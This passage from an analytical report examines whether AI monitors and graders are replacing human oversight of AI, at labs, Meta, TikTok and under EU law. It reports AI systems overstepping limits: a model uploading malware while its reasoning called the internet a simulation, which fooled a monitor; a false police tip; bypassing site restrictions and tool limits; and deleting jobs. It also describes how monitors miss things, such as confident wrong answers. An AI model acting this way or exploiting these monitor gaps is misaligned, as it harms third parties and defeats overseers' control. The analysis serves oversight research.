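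Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and in May 2026 it handed the tool to an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, so Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added more realistic scenarios.

Researchers can measure an auditor's accuracy by planting a flaw for it to find. In one exercise, an AI auditor working without human help identified 7 of 10 quirks planted in an older Claude model. The most recent exercise described in the April report used a model trained to insert bugs into code only after it had been used repeatedly with the same memory file. The audit missed this behavior, but Anthropic's monitors detected it.

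Audits also gave Anthropic no warning about Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious of the four incidents. Anthropic later simulated similar exercises, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Before release, nobody had tested the model on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. An automated audit can run far more tests than people can, but it may still miss a situation nobody thought to include.

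### How often AI graders agree with experts

An AI reviewer can fail in two ways. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) defines the miss rate as the share of real problems a monitor fails to flag, and the false alarm rate as the share of harmless cases it flags.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an AI grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of a model's answers to legal questions. The grader passed only about 3% of the answers that people marked wrong, but failed 15% of those that people marked right. Other graders are too lenient. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a GPT-5.4 grader gave a student-policy chatbot an average of 1.44 out of 2 for correctness, while people gave it 1.24. Their agreement on individual answers was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

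AI graders do best when they have a clear standard to apply. *GradeLegal* (2026) gave GPT-5 a sample solution and a grading guide for German law exams. In public law, GPT-5's agreement with expert graders reached 0.911 (1 is perfect), which matched the agreement between human graders.

Grading AI's work may be harder than grading people's. *BenGER* (2026) also tested AI graders on German legal reasoning, and on average their scores almost matched human reviewers' scores. But when the researchers tested whether one AI grader could replace an expert, it passed on answers written by people and failed on answers written by AI. The study had only five human reviewers, so it could not firmly establish this difference. If the difference is real, a grader's record on human work will overstate how well it can oversee other models.

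Human experts are an imperfect standard too. In *BenGER*, the reviewers' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed on which report was better 58% of the time, while an AI grader agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time. The comparison covered only 10 pairs, so the AI's true agreement rate could plausibly be between 54% and 80%.

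AI review is very cheap. *AutoRAS* (2026) tested four models as monitors on 100 transcripts of AI systems answering quiz and math questions. The monitors matched human labels 95% to 97% of the time. Reviewing all 100 transcripts cost between $0.17 and $4.89, or less than five cents each. A person earning $30 an hour who spent five minutes on each would cost $2.50 per transcript. However, reviewing hours of work by an AI agent would cost much more than reviewing a quiz answer. The accuracy figures may also overstate the monitors' ability. The monitors checked each transcript for nine types of failure, and if most were absent, a monitor that reported nothing would also have scored well.

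### Human reviewers get tired

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, used to ask users by default to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how people who see too many of these prompts stop paying attention. In auto mode, an AI classifier, rather than the user, decides whether to block each action.

Anthropic compared human testers with a classifier by inserting a dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time and the classifier 89%, according to Hyrax. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

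Adding the human check to the AI classifier would have helped little, even if their errors were unrelated. The classifier missed 11% of the commands, and people would have missed about 86% of those, leaving 9.5% of all the commands uncaught.

But this was a test of people clicking through routine prompts, which is a weak form of human oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of such prompts, yet according to Hyrax they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. They seem to pay more attention when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. According to Resilient Cyber, Anthropic warns that auto mode cannot simply replace careful human checks on critical systems.

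Auto mode's miss rate also depends heavily on the test:

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| Commands planted in testers' sessions | 11% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial examples of data theft | 5.7% |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, tested by outsiders | 81% |

gu-log (2026) gives the second and third figures, which come from Anthropic, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the last. The outside researchers chose tasks where it was unclear how much the user had permitted, and used another Claude model, with some human checking, to decide which actions were dangerous. Their 81% therefore says little about ordinary use, but it suggests that auto mode is much less reliable when permission is ambiguous.

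People can also fail to act on an accurate warning from AI. Anthropic uses AI to flag flawed training tasks, such as those that reward a model for cheating. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that human reviewers sometimes dismissed these flags as false alarms, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have.

### When two reviewers make the same mistake

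A company could add a second AI reviewer to catch what the first one misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose there are 1,000 problems and each reviewer, working alone, misses 10% of them:

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Problems the first reviewer misses | 100 | 100 |
| Of those, problems the second reviewer catches | 90 | 40 |
| Problems both miss | 10 (1%) | 60 (6%) |

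Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of problems. If their errors are independent, the second misses 10% of what the first missed, so both miss 1%. If the second misses 60% of what the first missed, both miss 6%. Testing each reviewer separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 10% in either case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They started from an existing formula that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

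similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, independent reviewers are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Reviewers with shared errors are both right 86% of the time and both wrong 6% of the time, so they agree 92% of the time. Their similarity is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, compared with 0 for independent reviewers. Goel and colleagues refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for how likely each model was to give each answer.

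The researchers then had nine AI graders mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a grader from another company does not fully solve the problem, because the graders also favored similar models outside their own family.

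*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. (The 60% in the worked example is a different measure, how often the second reviewer fails when the first one does.) Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model grading another marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself.

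Some of the overlap may come from questions with one especially tempting wrong answer, or with a mistake in the answer key. Both studies used models that are now old, but Goel and colleagues found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, so the problem may persist in newer models.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found something similar in 26 newer AI graders of Thai bar exam answers. Where the grading rules left room for judgment, three human examiners split between two reasonable readings, while the AI graders overwhelmingly adopted the one most of the humans preferred. The AI graders weren't necessarily wrong, but using all 26 added little diversity of opinion compared with using one.

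Combining different models can still help. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small graders from different model families tracked human ratings better than one large grader. It also cites a study in which two small graders each gave very consistent scores but matched human ratings poorly.

### Too much for people to read

Supporters of AI oversight argue that people cannot do the job alone. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 4,000 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched. In the four incidents, each run contained between 10 and 34 hours of the model's work, so a minute would rarely be enough. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports a similar argument from the company, that models behave in too many ways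 for researchers to audit by hand. Without AI, most of this material would realistically go unreviewed, just as most tenants without a lawyer would get no help.

People could learn a lot about common problems by reading a random sample of transcripts themselves. But if one transcript in 10,000 contains a serious failure, a sample of 500 has only about a 5% chance of including one. People therefore need AI most for finding rare failures, where its accuracy is hardest to measure.

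### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose 10 out of a million transcripts are dangerous. A monitor that flags nothing is 99.999% accurate. A useful monitor might catch nine of the ten, but with a 1% false alarm rate it would also flag about 10,000 harmless transcripts. If a second stage removes 95% of those, people still have to read about 500, and the second stage may also discard some of the nine real cases. In two tests of Anthropic's newer pipeline, the second stage discarded most of the real problems, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

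A monitor also misses harmful actions that it doesn't check. Anthropic's main action monitor checks a 25% sample of potentially harmful actions by the company's most common coding agents, and 0.2% of some other traffic. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an agent outside this monitoring that deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive system. Staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

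Anthropic later ran its existing monitors on transcripts of the first three hacking incidents:

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor, which reads transcripts afterward | Auto mode, which can block actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions and would probably have missed the incident | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
| Internal research model | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model described the harm in its reasoning | Would have blocked 7% of actions |
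| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Would have blocked 55% of actions |

Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code library that programmers use, and 15 systems installed it. Its written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, and the offline monitor accepted this and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the transcript, the share of actions the monitor flagged rose to about 50%. The April report describes a similar weakness. Monitoring detected about 90% of the cheating methods Anthropic tested, but did not reliably detect one in which a model states a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepts it.

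The two monitors failed on different incidents, so together they would probably have caught all three. This is the benefit of independent errors, which here came from giving the monitors different instructions and information. Anthropic says its newest monitors reliably catch all these behaviors, but it built them after learning about the incidents, so this does not show how well they would catch a new kind of failure.

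### Where AI oversight is adequate

If "adequate" means that most users or officials accept it, AI oversight is probably already adequate for everyday programming. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, though Enterprise customers still have to turn it on.

There is also good evidence that AI oversight works for frequent problems with a clear standard, such as grading an exam against a sample solution. People can check some of the results, measure how often the AI is wrong and correct its mistakes. AI is a better overseer than a tired user who approves almost everything.

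Nobody knows whether AI oversight is adequate for rare, serious failures. OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, triggered a moderate alert, and no real conversation triggered the most severe one. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. That is reassuring about problems employees can see, but the figures would be the same if both the monitor and the employees had missed something more serious.

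## Is AI oversight displacing human oversight of AI?

At Meta and TikTok, AI has taken over checks that people used to make. At AI laboratories, the clearest change in 2026 was toward more human oversight, as companies let small teams of outside evaluators examine their models after some alarming incidents. The social media cases are only partly about AI overseeing AI, since Meta's reviewers checked changes to its products, including its algorithms, and TikTok's moderators checked what people posted. But both cases show companies giving human reviewers' work to software once they think the software is good enough.

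### Meta automates its risk reviews

Meta employees used to assess whether changes to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. No update could go out to users without their approval. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*, described internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews.

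Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met these requirements. A person may review the project if it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback, but human review is no longer the default.

Meta replaced its reviewers with an AI system and the judgment of the people whose work is under review. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch products.

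Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and keeping human expertise for new and complex issues, but the documents showed it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* reports that Meta also said it had invested over $8 billion in its privacy program. That total does not show how much went to human reviewers.

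The company audits its automated system's decisions. The protection this gives depends on how many it audits, which Allyn and Bond's article does not report. Suppose the system handles 900 changes and misses a serious risk in nine of them. If auditors recheck a random 5% of the changes, they have only about a 37% chance of checking any of the nine.

In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization. Business Insider reported that Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company needed fewer people in some areas because of its progress with automated controls. This is unusually direct evidence of displacement because the explanation came from the company itself.

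Meta might have reduced human review even without AI. It wanted to launch products faster than its competitors, and it had recently ended its fact-checking program and loosened its rules on hate speech. But current and former employees said that an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Meta to review its products for privacy risks, so it could not stop reviewing them altogether. If the commission accepts automated reviews, AI lets Meta meet that requirement with far fewer people.

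### TikTok replaces moderators with AI and cheaper workers

In July 2025, TikTok announced plans to cut about 165 jobs in Berlin, 150 of them in its trust and safety department, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks large layoffs. The Guardian's *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI* (2025) reports that TikTok planned to give the work to AI and contract workers, and that the Berlin staff went on strike.

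The following month, TikTok told London staff that it was considering ending moderation work there, and that hundreds of people could lose their jobs. The company said it wanted to concentrate expertise in fewer places and that AI had become much more capable, according to Neowin's *TikTok letting go of hundreds of UK moderators for AI systems*.

TikTok supported its case by pointing out that automated systems made 85% of its takedowns. That figure does not show how well the systems work, because it includes only posts that TikTok removed and omits harmful posts that both the software and the moderators missed. The remaining 15% may also include the cases that most need human judgment.

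Tight budgets explain many cuts in public services, but they are a weaker explanation at TikTok. Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok AI Shift Puts UK Content Moderation Staff at Risk* reports that the company's European revenue was growing and that the UK's Online Safety Act had just given it stricter duties. A law that requires safer results does not necessarily protect the moderators' jobs.

Cheaper human labor is a stronger rival explanation. The British investigative newsroom TBIJ (2024) reported that some contract moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in the UK. TikTok could cut its wage bill sharply by moving the work to lower-wage countries, even if AI did none of it.

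According to Vox Markets, the Communication Workers Union said that TikTok announced the London cuts a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition, and that the timing "stinks of union-busting". The eating disorder helpline in the United States closed in similar circumstances. In both cases, managers could present the switch to AI as progress, whatever their other motives.

The OECD's *TikTok Lays Off Moderators, Increases Reliance on AI for Content Moderation* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded concerns about users' safety but no reported harm from the change. The entry dates from the week of the London announcement, which was too early to judge the change's effects.

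### Counting the people who oversee AI

To find out whether AI laboratories are making similar cuts, a researcher would need several years of figures from each one on how many people review models' behavior, what they cost and what share of transcripts they read. The researcher would also need the same figures from regulators about their own staff. The available data are much less complete.

The figures on human oversight mostly concern money, apart from the 50 or so transcripts a week that Anthropic's researchers read from one monitor. In September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating AI, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That averages at least $200 million a year each, but some of it could go to software rather than people. The nonprofit evaluator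 METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

These figures do not show whether a laboratory has more or fewer human reviewers than a year ago, but the funding suggests that AI monitors have not stopped companies and donors from paying for outside scrutiny.

Human oversight can also shrink without anyone losing a job. If a laboratory doubles its reviewers while its models do ten times as much work, the share of that work checked by people falls to a fifth of what it was. This may be the more realistic danger at companies that are growing quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

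METR's own project shows how small the human effort is. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. METR was studying the pace of research rather than reading transcripts, but if its staff had spent all that time reading one transcript a minute, they would have read about 66,000, or one in every 7,300 of those that Anthropic searched for hacking incidents.

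### When the human overseer is the weak substitute

Counting people can also mislead, because a person officially in charge of an AI system may not be able to control it. Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, made this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, for example in decisions about bail or benefits.

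Green found two main flaws in policies that require human oversight of algorithms. First, people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad recommendations, override good ones and often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of a human overseer makes a flawed algorithm seem acceptable. An agency can adopt a tool that would otherwise look too risky and, when something goes wrong, blame the caseworker who approved the tool's decision.

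By this argument, a nominal overseer is an easy substitute for a stronger safeguard, such as independent testing or a decision not to use the algorithm. The overseer can weaken pressure for that safeguard just as a chatbot can weaken pressure for lawyers. Meta's new process carries a similar risk, since an engineer who confirms that a product meets the AI system's requirements is signing off on it without necessarily checking it independently.

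Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight would work. The public would have a chance to review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

In Anthropic's test of routine approvals, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than an AI classifier did, which complicates the case for protecting human oversight. Keeping those approvals would preserve a human role but add little safety. However, even an inattentive overseer may be the only person with the authority to stop a system or answer for its mistakes, so removing the role without replacing that authority could make things worse.

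### Europe's delayed duty

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

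The article already addresses part of Green's criticism. It says overseers should be aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. Another article requires organizations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems in August 2026. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. That explanation does not involve AI oversight, so the delay is not evidence that AI oversight is displacing human oversight.

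Even when it applies, Article 14 will leave a large gap, because it covers high-risk uses of AI, while separate rules cover the developers of general-purpose models. A laboratory would not break Article 14 merely by replacing the people who read its models' transcripts with AI monitors.

### Outside evaluators move in

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge after news that his company's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Both companies also signed a voluntary agreement at the White House.

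On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving this access to a METR team. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and tools like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise.

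A month later, OpenAI named four organizations that would work with it, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people there for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Another, the nonprofit Transluce, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own safety tests, as set out in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for all four:

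| Evaluator | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can require redactions and decides what qualifies |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
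| METR at OpenAI | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, including failures its monitors missed | The first phase covers only that training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's tests detect behavior such as deception | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

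Several of these projects exist partly because AI oversight exists. METR and Apollo will both look for failures that OpenAI's monitors missed or could miss. So while AI monitors take over reading transcripts, they may also create a new kind of human work, testing the monitors.

### What the evaluators cannot do

The evaluators at OpenAI have much less access than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

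OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

At Anthropic, the greater difficulty is public access to the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

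METR did its earlier work on weaker terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that Anthropic could have blocked their review but removed nothing from it. They based that review only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Deeper access lets evaluators learn more, but more of what they learn is information the company wants to keep secret. Readers can't check that evidence themselves, so they must trust the evaluator's judgment.

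That makes independence especially important. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture, but says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

Before the October announcement, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that METR could not check the company. It objected that METR had too few staff, that some of them had close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave them. The last objection is the most serious, because METR's access comes from Anthropic, whereas a government can give bank examiners legal powers. METR can publish a damaging conclusion, but this doesn't give it the power to stop a model's release. If human oversight requires both scrutiny and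 the power to intervene, the embedded teams provide only the scrutiny.

Voluntary evaluators could weaken pressure for stronger safeguards. In the experiments on pollution, voluntary company programs reduced demand for strict rules, and legislators might respond to these evaluators the same way. The evaluators seem aware of this risk. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such work "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access and resources or companies give little weight to their findings. Transluce wrote that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight.

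So far, scrutiny has added to political pressure. According to NPR, METR's report on Anthropic prompted some people in the field to call for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Anthropic also plans to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote as a witness who recalled seeing someone matching a description. The model had been carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

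Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model submitted it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7, according to WADK's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026). The tip had gone to spam and never reached a detective.

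This was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the hacking incidents it had reported earlier.

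Anthropic's oversight didn't catch the tip promptly, but that doesn't show human reviewers would have been faster. A person sampling transcripts at random could easily have missed it too. A rule against submitting forms, or a requirement that a person approve each one, might have prevented the tip.

Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). The disclosure prompted the White House to direct AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). These responses restricted AI systems or pressured companies, but they did not necessarily add human reviewers.

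### Is AI oversight like a public service?

The Philadelphia case also shows a limit of the comparison with lawyers and nurses. A tenant in court knows when they have no lawyer, but the police did not know for 81 days that an AI model had sent them false information, and they could not complain until Anthropic told them. They also could not switch to another provider, because they weren't using Claude.

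| | Lawyers, nurses and tutors | Human oversight of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | Identifiable clients, patients and pupils | Almost everyone, each a little |
| How people learn of a failure | Often from their own experience | Often only if the company discloses it |
| What they miss when the people go | A person who helped them | Nothing they ever saw |
| Who decides on cuts | Often elected officials, in public budgets | Mostly managers, in private |
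| Who is organized to object | Unions, professional bodies and charities | Evaluators, some employees and campaign groups |

Most of these differences suggest that the public will rarely complain about weaker oversight of AI. The public learned of Meta's plan from news reports, including NPR's, which relied on internal documents. Many users may also want less human oversight because it slows them down. For example, programmers who no longer have to approve every command are unlikely to campaign for the return of approval prompts.

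But if people already rarely complain, an AI substitute can't reduce complaints much. Like the tenants' group, people campaign only if they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. Suppose better human oversight is worth 0.5 units to each person, a campaign has a 50% chance of success, and the effort of taking part is equivalent to losing 1 unit. The expected gain is 0.25 units, which is less than the effort, so nobody campaigns even without an AI monitor. Adding a good AI monitor then doesn't change the public's behavior, though it may matter much more to the managers and officials who decide whether to pay for human reviewers.

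Organized groups can fill part of the gap. Like the doctors' unions in England, evaluators such as METR and Apollo know the subject, have full-time staff and benefit from demand for human scrutiny. Unlike a union, however, they may need the companies they examine to keep granting them access, which would give them a reason to soften their criticism.

### Incidents, quiet periods and staff time

Visible incidents can create political pressure even when the public complains little, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Courts in England received more money once the backlog of criminal cases became impossible to ignore, and AI companies accepted outside evaluators within weeks of a frightening failure. AI oversight can help expose such failures. AI agents searching old transcripts found the first of Anthropic's hacking incidents, which the company then disclosed. A monitor that finds problems can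 strengthen the case for human oversight, provided the company publishes the findings.

The opposite could happen if monitors become very good at catching minor problems. Suppose a company has 100 minor incidents a year, 20 of which become public. If monitors prevent 90 of the 100, and a fifth of the rest still become public, officials will hear of two. The number of warnings that made officials pay attention would have fallen by 90%, while the chance of a rare, serious failure might not have changed. This is a prediction, and the events of 2026 do not yet support it.

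AI oversight can also help a small staff do more. Suppose ten people each read 200 transcripts a week, chosen at random from a million, and the company then adds an AI monitor that picks out the 500 most worrying. The company could keep all ten reviewers and give each transcript about 48 minutes of attention instead of 12, or it could keep three and still have someone read every flagged transcript. Meta described the first benefit in its content moderation, where it said AI "frees up capacity for our reviewers" to concentrate on likely violations, but it later cut jobs in its risk reviews.

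The pilots at OpenAI will soon provide a small test of whether laboratories keep outside scrutiny or let AI monitors replace it. Transluce's pilot ends in January 2027, with a fuller assessment planned for early that year, and Apollo's lasts four months. If OpenAI widens access after several quiet months, outside scrutiny will have continued after the alarm that helped create it had faded. If OpenAI lets the work lapse and says its AI monitors are enough, that would be direct evidence of crowding out. A lapse without that explanation might only mean that people had stopped paying attention.

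## Which rules can keep human safeguards funded?

The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there with the companies' permission, and Vermont's tenant lawyers kept their program only while legislators funded it. Rules can make such safeguards harder to withdraw. A government can set a minimum budget, give people a right to a human decision or reserve some work for professionals, but all of these rules have loopholes. The best-studied one, a spending floor in American school funding, was for years too low to protect any funding.

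### A spending floor too low to matter

Title I, a federal program that began in 1965, gives American school districts money according to how many poor children they serve. Congress wanted it to pay for extra teaching, but a district that receives $1 million can cut its own school spending by the same amount, leaving its pupils with nothing extra. Some early recipients made little effort to hide this. *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon 2003) cites a 1970 complaint about a New Mexico district that used Title I money for arts and crafts, on the theory that these would improve "small muscle" coordination.

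Congress responded with a maintenance-of-effort rule, which limits how far a recipient can cut its own spending when new money arrives. A district could lose part of its grant if its state and local revenue fell below 90% of the previous year's level. The district could measure the drop by total revenue or revenue per pupil, whichever suited it better.

Gordon concluded that the rule was irrelevant even to the poorest districts. In 1992, Title I supplied about 2% of the average district's spending, and close to 10% in the 1% of districts that relied on it most. A district with $49 million of its own money and a $1 million grant could cut its own spending by $4.9 million, almost five times the grant, without penalty. The next year's floor would then be 90% of its reduced spending.

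A second condition requires Title I money to "supplement, not supplant" other funding. Compliance is hard to prove for the same reason crowding out is: it depends on what a district would have spent without the grant. A 2015 law instead requires a district to show that its formula for dividing state and local money gives each school what it would get if Title I did not exist. An auditor can check this formula much more easily than the district's intentions. However, the formula only governs how a district divides its money, so a district that cuts every school equally can still pass.

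### Crowding out took three years

Gordon measured how districts responded to changes in their Title I grants, which depended on census counts of poor children that the government updated only once every ten years. When the 1990 counts replaced the 1980 ones in 1993, some districts' grants jumped and others' fell, although actual poverty had changed little that year. Gordon compared about 7,000 districts and estimated how much each additional dollar of Title I money changed their revenue.

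| Time since the update | Change in local revenue | Change in total revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One year | −$0.20 | +$0.98 |
| Two years | −$0.95 | +$0.54 |
| Three years | −$1.21 | −$0.04 |

At first, almost every grant dollar reached the schools. By the third year, local governments had cut their own contributions enough to offset the grants. An auditor who looked only at the first year would have concluded that the grants were working as Congress intended. A city that checks its legal aid budget only 12 months after launching a chatbot could miss later cuts in the same way.

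Gordon warned that the exact figures are uncertain. The third-year estimate for spending on teaching was a gain of 12 cents per dollar, but the plausible range runs from a loss of about $1 to a gain of about $1.20. *The Poverty Gap in School Spending* also points out that Gordon's result comes from a fairly marginal change in an existing program. When Title I was new, more of the money became additional school spending. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that each Title I dollar raised school spending by 50 cents in the average Southern district, and by more where districts had less room to cut local taxes.

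More recent evidence is more encouraging but reveals another loophole. Districts qualify for one part of Title I when at least 15% of their children are poor. Lee (2026), in *Supplanting or Supplementing?*, compared districts just above and below that line between 2008 and 2017. Districts that qualified showed no systematic drop in operating revenue, which pays for expenses such as teachers' salaries. But their capital spending was lower, by about 6% to 7% of the average, mainly because they built and borrowed less.

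Lee's explanation is that since the 1990s states had tightened the rules on operating budgets, often by requiring a minimum local contribution, but had largely left construction alone. The study did not test this directly. Poverty estimates had also become annual, which made grants harder to predict and plan around. Still, the pattern is consistent with districts saving money wherever the rules are weakest. Lee also cites studies of large urban districts where officials moved other money for disadvantaged pupils away from schools that had just qualified for Title I.

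### What a better floor would look like

Suppose a state gives a county a free AI legal tool on condition that the county keeps funding its lawyers, who cost $1 million a year. If the floor were 90% of the previous year's spending, as in Title I, the county could spend $900,000 in the first year, $810,000 in the second and $729,000 in the third. A floor of 100% would prevent these cuts, but three years of 3% inflation would still reduce what the money buys by about 8.5%. The state would have to raise the floor with costs, and preferably with the number of people who need help.

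The state would also have to decide which spending counts toward the floor. If the floor covers only lawyers' salaries, the county can cut spending on interpreters and paralegals, as school districts did with buildings.

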